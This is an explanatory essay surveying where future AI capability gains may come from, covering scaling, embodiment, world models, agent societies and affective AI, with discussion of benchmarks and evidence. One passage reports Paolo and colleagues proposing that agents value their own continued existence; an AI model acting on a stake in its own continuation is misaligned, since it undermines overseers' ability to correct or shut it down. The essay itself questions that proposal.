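# Where the next major advances in AI capability will come from

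## The question, the five directions and how progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2010s, and many of its best-known gains came from training a neural network on a great deal of data, then training a bigger one on more. Researchers disagree about whether the next large gains will come the same way. Some expect them mainly from larger and better-trained models of the current kind. Others expect them from machines that learn through a body, software that operates robots and laboratories, groups of AI systems that work together, or emotional relationships between people and AI.

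People are already making career and investment decisions based on these guesses. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT). He has since launched a company, AMI Labs, to build an alternative, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. The article acknowledges that scaling still works and that there is little hard evidence it will stop working soon.

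### How a foundation model works

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, coined the term *foundation model* for any model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. Foundation models are built on neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. Those strengths, called weights or parameters, store what the network has learned. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

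In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of existing data, usually the next word of a text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next word. Developers then adapt the model in *post-training*. An important part of this stage is *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and reward. For example, the model attempts a programming problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to successful attempts more likely.

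Computing power also matters after training ends. *Test-time compute* is the computing power a model uses while it answers, for example on a long chain of reasoning before the final reply. Increasing it can raise a model's scores substantially. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 36% on a set of competition mathematics problems in its default setting, and at 78% when it can use up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning.

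*Scaling* here means improving models with more computing power, data and parameters by broadly the same method. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts wrote, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from model size alone. Whether this counts as scaling or a change of method is partly a matter of labels, but much of the argument about whether scaling has "stalled" depends on it. Researchers who want one number for all the inputs use *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If physical computing power triples and a better algorithm needs half the computation for the same result, effective compute grows sixfold.

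A foundation model on its own only turns an input into an output. It becomes an *agent* when software around it, often called a scaffold, lets it work toward a goal over many steps by running a command, reading the result, and using it to choose the next command. In a *multi-agent system*, several agents divide a task and exchange messages or share memory.

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A robot with one can compare the likely results of several movements before making any of them. According to Transformer, this kind of planning so far works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

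### Five directions

OpenAI's move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the standard example of scaling a foundation model. The language model grew from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters. Bommasani and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description in ordinary language, an ability that nobody had specifically trained or expected.

*Embodiment* means learning and acting through a body with sensors, so that each action changes what the system senses next. The hope is that contact with the physical world teaches something that text does not. In an early example, a robot running on Meta's world model V-JEPA 2 learned to follow commands to move objects it had not seen before.

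By contrast, linking digital systems to robots lets software use the knowledge it already has to act in the physical world. The usual tool is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA, for example, turns a camera image and a written request into the motions of a robot arm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it among the robotics systems that are general-purpose AI. This direction also includes language models that choose experiments for automated laboratories.

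*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, mentions networks of agents that propose new uses for existing drugs, with the proposals competing in a tournament. Such a network can be built from existing models.

The last direction is *affective*, meaning that it concerns recognising emotion, expressing it, being guided by it, or forming attachments. Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, are the obvious example. They now have tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a small share of users show signs of greater loneliness and less social engagement. The apps' popularity is evidence of demand, but the claim that emotional relationships will make AI more capable needs separate support.

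These directions can advance together, and they are not the only possible ones. Genewein and colleagues list four routes beyond human-level AI: scaling, new algorithmic paradigms, groups of agents, and AI that improves AI research. They leave out general robotics and expect that several routes may advance at once and compound.

### Three ways a direction can matter

A direction can raise general capability, making a system better at many tasks at once, including tasks nobody trained it for. It can extend existing capability to a new domain. Or it can organise existing capability better, so that the same models get more done by dividing up work, using better tools or checking each other's output.

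Waymo's self-driving cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads, plus billions in simulation, according to Transformer. They have successfully extended AI to a new domain, since methods that already worked on images now work in traffic. But this is only a small gain in general capability, because the driving system cannot write an article and needed far more practice than a human learner, who reaches a driving test after about 50 hours behind the wheel. The gain would be larger if experience on the road improved a model's reasoning about unrelated problems, which experiments can test.

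Many disputes over direction come from confusing these senses. Someone who calls robots the next big step may mean that machines will take up physical work, which could change the economy a great deal without making models more capable in general. Or they may mean that models will never reason properly without a body. Successful warehouse robots would support the forecast about work but wouldn't settle the claim about reasoning. Affective AI is ambiguous in the same way. Better emotional skill might open up companionship and care as domains, or it might, as some advocates hold, be an ingredient of general intelligence.

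### Benchmarks and why they wear out

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years because the best models all do about equally well on them, which is called *saturation*. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by its standard error (the statistical noise expected in such a gap). The index equals 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which means that the fifth-best model trailed the best by less than about 0.6 standard errors.

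A benchmark can saturate before models have mastered the skill it tests. Five models can cluster at a low score because they share a weakness, and the test may become informative again when someone finds a better method. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions secret seemed to make no difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

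### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To follow progress past the life of any single test, Epoch AI stitches many tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability (its slope), and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together.

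The scale works because some models have taken several of the tests, which links the results. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on the competition problems mentioned above. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 91% on those competition problems and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. None of these three tests would measure both models well on its own.

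Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that its *Epoch Capabilities Index* drew on 41 benchmarks. The index's units are arbitrary because Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. In their data, Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues more generally that any single index hides differences among a model's abilities.

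*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much is lost by reducing capability to one number, using a different leaderboard and 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. When the variation shared by the benchmarks was split into three underlying factors, one factor accounted for 74.5% of it. Using several factors predicted scores on a withheld benchmark slightly better than using one, but the improvement was only about 0.04 on a scale where the total variance is roughly 1, and it reversed under a different family of prediction methods. One number therefore seems a decent summary of this kind of ability. But all twelve benchmarks test things a model does on a computer, and Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had taken it. The results therefore cannot show whether models that are better at computer tasks are also better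 at physical ones.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI agent on more than a hundred tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

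A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; agents usually finish them much faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do half of every kind of two-hour work. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

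The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. All are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. The human times are for people new to the project, so people who know the codebase would be faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The measure is also becoming less useful as agents improve, like the benchmarks it was meant to outlast. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

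The index and the time horizon are not fully independent measures of progress. Ho and colleagues found that index-style capability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so a rise in both measures is closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

### What the measures leave out

Physical skill is the largest omission from these measures. A robot that learned to fold laundry would change neither the Epoch index nor METR's horizon. Social skill is nearly as absent. METR notes that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have measures of success that no program can score. Otherwise strong models also failed at simple things such as counting objects and reasoning about physical space, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a press summary of the international report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gave the lack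 of any comprehensive measure as its reason for developing its own capability indicators.

This tilts the comparison toward scaling, which has long data series behind it. Genewein and colleagues say it is the only one of their four routes with a history to extrapolate. Advocates of embodiment or affective AI can fairly reply that the measures were designed for scaling. That explains why evidence for their directions is missing, but it doesn't show that those directions work, and failures are also hard to see without an agreed measure.

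### Matched budgets

If ten agents working together answer more research questions than one agent but use ten times the computing power, the result doesn't show whether the teamwork helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than doubled its mathematics score just by being given room to reason, so a lone agent might do as well as the team if it had the same computing power. A *matched-budget* comparison removes this doubt by giving every system the same computing power, tools and instructions. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether adding agents uses computing power more or less efficiently than building a larger model, and a test of this sort could settle it.

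The same logic applies to the other directions. A model trained on robot data should be compared with a model given the same amount of extra training on something else, and a prompt with emotional content should be compared with a neutral prompt of the same length. Published leaderboards seldom include such controls. Ho and colleagues note that the outside results in their data generally do not use the same scaffold for every model.

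Matching the conditions of a comparison is difficult. A team may lose at a small budget and win at a large one, so a comparison at one budget settles little. Using the same setup for every model can also be unfair, because a setup that suits one may work badly for another. METR therefore picks a scaffold for each model after trial runs. For claims about a new domain, there may be no rival to match; for example, a language model can't lift a cup, however much extra reasoning it does.

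### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on this question, and they support different conclusions. Arguments can show that a direction is coherent and what would have to be true for it to succeed, but not that it does succeed. Measured trends show how fast something has improved and which inputs grew alongside it, but they do not separate causes on their own, because computing power, data and spending have grown while algorithms have improved.

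Controlled experiments can separate causes, especially when budgets are matched, but they usually use small models, short tasks and simulated settings. Reports from real use show that a system worked in practice, but the organisation reporting has often built the system, may not publish failures, and rarely has a comparison group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness afterwards. Surveys, forecasts and investment figures show what informed people expect. They are useful mainly where other evidence is missing, and they are weaker evidence when those people have a stake in the outcome or have all based their views on the same few charts.

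## The arguments for scaling and for learning from the physical world

The best-known argument for scaling comes from Rich Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power have far outperformed methods built on human expertise. Many people now cite the essay to support building ever larger language models, although Sutton has since become a prominent critic of such models.

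### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's explanation starts from the falling price of computing. Over a typical research project, the available computing power hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a system is to add what experts know about the problem. Over a somewhat longer period, the same money buys vastly more computation, and methods that can use it perform better. Researchers could in principle combine expertise and computation, but Sutton says that in practice the two compete for researchers' time, and hand-built knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

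He gives four cases. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game. The programs that succeeded at Go about 20 years later combined search with learning to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks have since replaced those programs.

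Sutton says that in each field, researchers built in their own knowledge, which helped at first and then held them back, until someone made a breakthrough by scaling up search and learning. He thinks those two methods can make use of almost any amount of computing power. He also warns against building in human ideas about space, objects or groups of agents, because the real world is too complex for such ideas to capture. He thinks researchers should instead build systems that can discover these things for themselves.

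This is a good explanation of why clever designs so often lose, but it rests on four examples that Sutton chose, and he doesn't look for exceptions. In all four, a program can get a fairly clear signal of success, such as a won game or a correct transcript. Search and learning need such a signal, and much human work doesn't provide one. Some human knowledge also survived. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) pointed out in his reply, *A Better Lesson*, that convolution is itself a human insight about pictures.

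### Does the lesson cover language models?

Sutton's claim is about computation. He wrote his essay before GPT-3 existed, and he doesn't mention large language models. He also doesn't promise that any particular method will keep improving, or say what happens when a method runs out of data. Data limits matter for language models because people write new text far more slowly than chipmakers add computing power.

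Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about this in the September 2025 episode *Richard Sutton*. Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use enormous amounts of computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of methods that rely on human knowledge losing to more general ones.

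But in his own history, he counted speech recognition as a victory for computation, even though these systems learn from huge collections of recorded human speech. So learning from data that people produced can't by itself put a method on the losing side.

Patel replied that supporters of language models also expect most future computing power to go into learning from experience, but think a language model is the best place to start. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started from human knowledge and scaled up afterwards, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He speculated that this is because people get locked into the first approach. Later in the interview he described the lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70. The lesson is good evidence against hand-written rules, but much weaker evidence for choosing between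 two methods that both learn and scale.

### Learning from experience

Sutton set out his alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo. They argue that imitating people can reproduce many human skills but can't produce discoveries that no human has made, and that in mathematics, coding and science the useful human data is nearly used up. They say that progress from such data is demonstrably slowing, but give no measurements. Silver and Sutton propose that a system generate its own data by acting and observing the results, so that the data improves as the system does.

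Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, which lets software check every step. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. It then became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

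Silver and Sutton want future agents to learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on the measured results of their actions. Developers often train today's models on ratings from people who judge an answer before anyone has tried it. Someone who rates cake recipes by reading them can only reward recipes that look good on paper, so the model never learns to make a cake that is better than the rater expected. If people bake the cake and report how it tasted, the model can learn that too. A health assistant could similarly learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate.

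Most real problems have no obvious score, though, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never moved beyond games and simulators to open-ended problems. They sketch a solution in which a neural network selects and combines signals to match the user's goal, and learns from the user's satisfaction to correct its mistakes.

AlphaProof doesn't settle whether this would work, because it does mathematics, which Sutton himself treats as a special case. When Patel pointed out that language models with reinforcement learning on top had also won gold at the Olympiad, Sutton said that mathematics is different because it is closer to computation and planning, whereas a system has to learn from the world what its actions will lead to.

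He has deeper objections to language models than the supply of data. He told Patel that a language model learns what a person would say next, not what will happen next. He argued that it has no goal in the outside world, so there is no standard for which reply was right, and that it doesn't change in response to unexpected events. Patel countered that predicting the next token is also a prediction, which training corrects, and that models working on a mathematics problem often recognize a bad approach and start again.

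Sutton's description fits pretraining better than what comes after it. A model rewarded when its code passes a test has a standard of success. He is right that the weights of a deployed model normally stay fixed, but Silver and Sutton's definition of trial-and-error learning includes adapting "in-context", which means using feedback in the text the model is currently working on without changing its weights.

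Much of the disagreement is about how people learn. Sutton thinks infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. In a Singapore talk covered in NUS News's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he supported this view with a video of a baby crawling around and examining toys. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. People copy their elders, and the knowledge builds up over generations. Sutton agreed but called this a small addition to basic trial and error. If he is right about that, a model that starts from text has learned only a thin top layer of intelligence, whereas it has a very large head start if culture explains most of the difference between people and squirrels.

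### The case for a body

Advocates of embodiment share Sutton's dislike of passive learning. Brooks, an early advocate within AI, argued in 1991 for starting from simple sensing and acting instead of abstract reasoning, and drew on walking robots that moved like insects.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue in *A Call for Embodied AI* that a language model can't keep revising its beliefs because it learns from a fixed dataset. In their view, it learns which words tend to occur together but not what causes what, because it never acts and sees the result. They add that it has nothing at stake, so it has no reason to care whether its statements are true. They see invented facts as a symptom of this, which further training on human feedback only covers up.

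The point about causes is strong. If someone only watches, it's hard to tell whether one event caused another or merely came before it, and trying things out is the usual way to find out. But this doesn't require a physical body. Paolo and colleagues define embodiment broadly enough that a network router that senses its traffic and adapts to it would qualify. A software agent that runs its own program, reads the error message and changes the code also gets causal feedback, at least about software.

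The claim about caring for truth is weaker. Paolo and colleagues suggest that agents should value their own continued existence and their ties to people, and would learn the value of truth as a result. They also say that social media recommendation systems are closer to embodiment than language models are, because these systems pursue a goal, keep learning from their users, and survive only if they do this well. But those systems learn whatever keeps people watching, which Paolo and colleagues concede can include addictive or harmful content. A system with something at stake has a reason to learn what protects that stake, which may or may not be the truth.

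Their experimental evidence is a 1963 study of kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein. One kitten could move around and control a carousel, while a second kitten only rode along and received the same visual input. Paolo and colleagues say the active kitten's vision developed normally and the passive kitten's didn't, and they conclude that interaction shapes cognitive abilities in general.

That goes well beyond what the experiment tested, which was vision in young animals whose brains were still developing. It provides no direct evidence about reasoning, language or artificial networks. Both kittens had bodies and differed in their control over movement, so the result supports learning by acting, which Sutton also wants and a simulator can provide, more than it supports robots. Paolo and colleagues themselves expect simulators to become as important to this research as datasets are now, and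 they think pretraining on internet data could give embodied systems a useful start.

Advocates of learning from the physical world also point out that every known intelligence is embodied. But every known intelligence before computers was also a living animal that ate and slept, so we can't tell from this which of those features matter.

### How much does a child see?

LeCun's case for learning from the physical world includes a calculation, which he gave in March 2024 to the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow of data through the optic nerves at about 20 megabytes per second. So the child's visual input is

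16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or more than 50 times as much as the text.

Some of the inputs are reasonable. Sixteen thousand hours over four years is 11 waking hours a day, and the reading time is right for someone who reads 250 words a minute. Two bytes per token is a little low. That is enough to store a token's ID number, but the text itself takes closer to four bytes, because a token is about three-quarters of an English word.

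The optic nerve figure matters most. The data scientist Tho Le (2025) explains in *Model Distillation* that it assumes a million nerve fibres per eye, each carrying 10 bytes per second. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a set of online notes that checks LeCun's numbers, cites another estimate of 8.75 megabits per second per eye. That is about 2 megabytes per second for both eyes, which would cut the child's total by a factor of ten.

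LeCun has since changed his comparison. In 2026 he told an audience in Paris that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes and that a four-year-old has seen about the same amount, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Another news site, The Decoder, reported that he gave 10¹⁴ bytes for the child alongside the old rate of 20 megabytes per second. Those two figures are inconsistent, because 16,000 hours at that rate gives ten times as much. A rate of about 2 megabytes per second would give 10¹⁴ bytes.

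| Assumptions | Text (bytes) | Child's vision by age four (bytes) | Child's share relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun in 2024: 2 bytes per token, 20 megabytes per second | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | about 58 times |
| Same text, 2 megabytes per second | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | about 6 times |
| 4 bytes per token, 2 megabytes per second | 4 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | about 3 times |
| LeCun in 2026 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | about equal |

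Even a correct byte count wouldn't settle much, because bytes aren't the same as information. An hour of looking at a wall delivers billions of bytes but almost no new information. Text holds more information per byte because writers have already condensed their experience into sentences like "glass breaks when you drop it." Fridman put this objection to LeCun, who replied that language is only an approximate record of what people know. Imagining how a water bottle would look if you turned it on its side, for example, has nothing to do with words.

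According to Le, LeCun also answers the objection that video is repetitive by arguing that a model needs redundancy to learn by predicting missing parts of its data. This is a fair point, because a model could learn nothing from data in which no part helped to predict any other. But it shifts the argument from how much data a child gets to how much structure the data contains, which nobody has measured in bytes.

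The byte count has two other problems. First, people born blind miss nearly all of this input and still grow up to reason and speak as well as anyone else, so general intelligence can't require large amounts of visual data. This doesn't refute embodiment, because blind people still touch things and move around. Second, counting only language gives the opposite result. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about 60 million words by age five, while GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens and some later models on trillions. By this measure, the child has thousands of times less data than the model. Together, the two counts suggest that children get by on much less language partly because they have other sources of data, and perhaps also because they learn more from each example. The counts don't show how much each reason contributes.

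LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated rather than physical.

### Predicting what matters

LeCun blames both the data and the way current models make predictions. A language model can give every possible next token a probability because its vocabulary is finite. A video could continue in far more ways than any model can list, and most of the differences are trivial. If you drop a bottle of water, you know it will fall and probably splash, but you can't predict each droplet. A model that has to predict every pixel wastes resources on the droplets and tends to produce a blurry average of the possibilities.

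*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) compares LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), to the way scientists describe a gas. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature, and it works because it ignores the position and speed of every molecule. JEPA aims to learn this kind of summary. During training, a network called an encoder turns a complete image or video clip into a list of numbers, and an encoder does the same for a damaged version. A predictor then tries to work out the first list from the second. Because the system doesn't have to redraw the missing pixels, the encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable.

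If the encoder in such a system gives the same output for every clip, the system can make perfect predictions without learning anything. LeCun calls this "collapse" and describes preventing it as the main difficulty in training.

The next step is to add actions, which makes the system a world model that can plan. Suppose that s is the encoder's summary of the current situation and a is a possible action. The world model predicts the next summary:

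s(t+1) = predictor(s(t), a(t))

The system plans by encoding the goal situation, predicting where different sequences of actions would lead, and searching for the sequence whose predicted final summary is closest to the goal. It can handle a new situation by searching again, even if it hasn't practised that exact task. For longer plans, LeCun proposes a hierarchy in which higher levels drop more detail and predict further ahead.

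This is a coherent account of something that language models do awkwardly, and it mostly avoids the hand-built knowledge Sutton warned about, because the system learns its own summary of the world. But the summary has to keep what matters for tasks nobody has thought of yet, and searching through long sequences of actions quickly takes a lot of computation. A robot used V-JEPA 2 to move unfamiliar objects, which shows that the idea works on short physical tasks but not that the same method could plan a business or write a proof.

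Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the company World Labs, also argues for world models. In her 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, she says that AI lacks spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space. She wants models that generate worlds that stay geometrically and physically consistent, accept images and actions as well as words, and predict what a scene will look like after an action. Unlike LeCun, who wants to avoid generating visible detail, Li wants models that can produce it. Film-making and robot simulation require that detail, though planning may not. Her argument is strongest for design, games and robotics, which deal directly with space, and weaker as a claim about general capability.

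### A missing way of learning

Other researchers think the main gap is in how models learn, whether or not they have a body. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He now expects a return to research "just with big computers", as Transformer quotes him. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what the models can do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants to push scaling as far as it will go, but thinks one or two more breakthroughs may also be necessary, possibly in continual learning or memory.

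Continual learning means picking up new knowledge while in use without losing the old. A new employee, for example, gradually learns what the clients like and how the office really works. A language model can read notes about those things, but its weights don't change, so it depends on being given the right notes. Sutton thinks no amount of advance training can remove the need for learning on the job, because the world is too big for a model to learn all its local details beforehand.

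The obvious fix is to keep training the model as it works, but neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton sees this as a sign of a more general problem, that training makes a network solve the problems it has seen but nothing in the training method makes it choose a solution that will also work on new ones. When models do generalise well, he credits researchers who tried many designs and kept the good ones. Patel's counterexample was coding, where a problem has many valid solutions and models keep getting better at finding ones that experienced developers like.

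Supporters of scaling reply to these critics that people have announced the limits of language models before and been wrong. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that language models could reason and plan only in a very primitive way, if at all. By late 2025 they had won Olympiad gold, and METR had measured GPT-5's time horizon on software tasks at more than two hours. LeCun's criticism has since narrowed. He told Manyika that a "pure" language model does no search, and that systems that generate many answers and pick the best one do a very primitive kind of search.

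Scaling may not deserve all the credit for this, because much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In Olympiad mathematics, the successful language models combined Patel's starting point with Sutton's trial and error, so both men can cite the result as support.

The predictions that language models proved wrong were also mostly about mathematics and programming, where there is plenty of written material and a program can often check the answer. LeCun's physical examples have held up better. In 2026 he could still point out that no car drives itself everywhere in all conditions and no household has a robot that can do what a ten-year-old does.

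## The arguments for societies of agents and for emotion

If nobody can work out alone how to live in the Arctic, as Patel's seal-hunting example suggests, then some of what people call human intelligence belongs to groups and not to any single brain. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) build on this idea in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They expect the next jump in machine intelligence to come from large societies of people and AI agents, not from one enormous model.

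### Intelligence as a social product

The three, who all belong to a Google research team, argue that each earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new social unit instead of improving the individual. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then produced what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet, in which each generation adds to what it inherits instead of rediscovering it. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members fully understood. The three give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy.

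Evans and colleagues see large language models as part of this sequence, because developers train them on the accumulated record of human communication. They imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, starts copies of itself, gives each copy a subtask and recombines the results. A copy that gets stuck could start a group of its own. They think large groups of agents will need institutions like the courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, regardless of who fills them.

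The history can also be explained by a limit on human brains. They can't grow quickly, so for the past few thousand years people could get more thinking done only through cooperation and better tools. AI developers don't face that limit, as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 showed. The history is good evidence that social organisation can raise intelligence while individuals stay the same, but it doesn't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should run more agents or build a bigger one.

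Evans and colleagues also cite their own finding that reasoning models produce a debate among several voices when they work on hard problems. But that debate happens inside one model, and it appeared when developers rewarded the model only for correct answers. If training can produce a useful society inside a single model, developers may not need to build one from separate agents.

### Minsky's agents and Dunbar's primates

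Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had already described the mind as a society in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which Evans and colleagues don't cite. He describes a mind as many small processes, which he calls agents, none of them intelligent on its own. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it in place, while a competing agent pushes towards knocking the tower down. Minsky thought intelligence came from the variety of these agents and how they were organised.

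Minsky's agents are simple and differ from one another, whereas most teams of AI agents today consist of complete, general models, often copies of the same one. His theory therefore offers little guidance on whether such a team will outperform one of its members, though it does suggest that variety matters more than the number of agents.

The claim about primates comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that species with a larger neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain live in larger groups. *Social Brain Hypothesis*, a study of wild chimpanzees, explains the usual interpretation, which is that living in stable groups favours bigger brains because primates have to keep track of lasting relationships. Wildebeest also gather in large numbers, but not in such stable groups.

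Evans and colleagues say that primate intelligence grew with group size and not with the difficulty of the habitat, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) combined 44 published analyses and found that social life is associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet is associated with brain size relative to body size. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) also concluded that both factors matter.

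It is also uncertain what kind of intelligence group living favours. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) gave a social test and a nonsocial test to 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social test but not on the nonsocial one. Six species is a small sample, but the result doesn't fit well with the idea that social life raises intelligence in general.

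Even if Dunbar is right that group life led to larger individual brains, larger brains are an upgrade to individual hardware, and Evans and colleagues say the earlier explosions were not upgrades of that kind. A supporter of scaling could therefore cite the same evidence from primates.

### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called general intelligence, or *g*. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for a similar number for groups. They had 699 people work in 192 small groups on tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming, moral decisions and planning a shopping trip. One factor, which they called *c*, accounted for about 43% of the variation in the groups' scores.

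Groups with a high *c* also tended to do better on a separate task, with a correlation of 0.52 for playing checkers against a computer and 0.28 for an architectural design problem. The average intelligence of the members correlated only weakly with *c*, at about 0.15. Groups scored higher when their members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

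Evans and colleagues cite this study for their claim that intelligence depends on the interaction of different perspectives, but researchers have argued about the study since it was published. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found 19 samples that tested for the factor, 12 of them from Woolley or her co-authors. All the attempts by Woolley or her co-authors succeeded, and all the independent ones failed partly or completely. The pooled data were more favourable to the factor. *c* correlated with performance on other tasks at 0.26, compared with only 0.06 for members' average intelligence. But Rowe and colleagues calculated that around 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably, and earlier meta-analyses had put the figure for average intelligence at 0.28.

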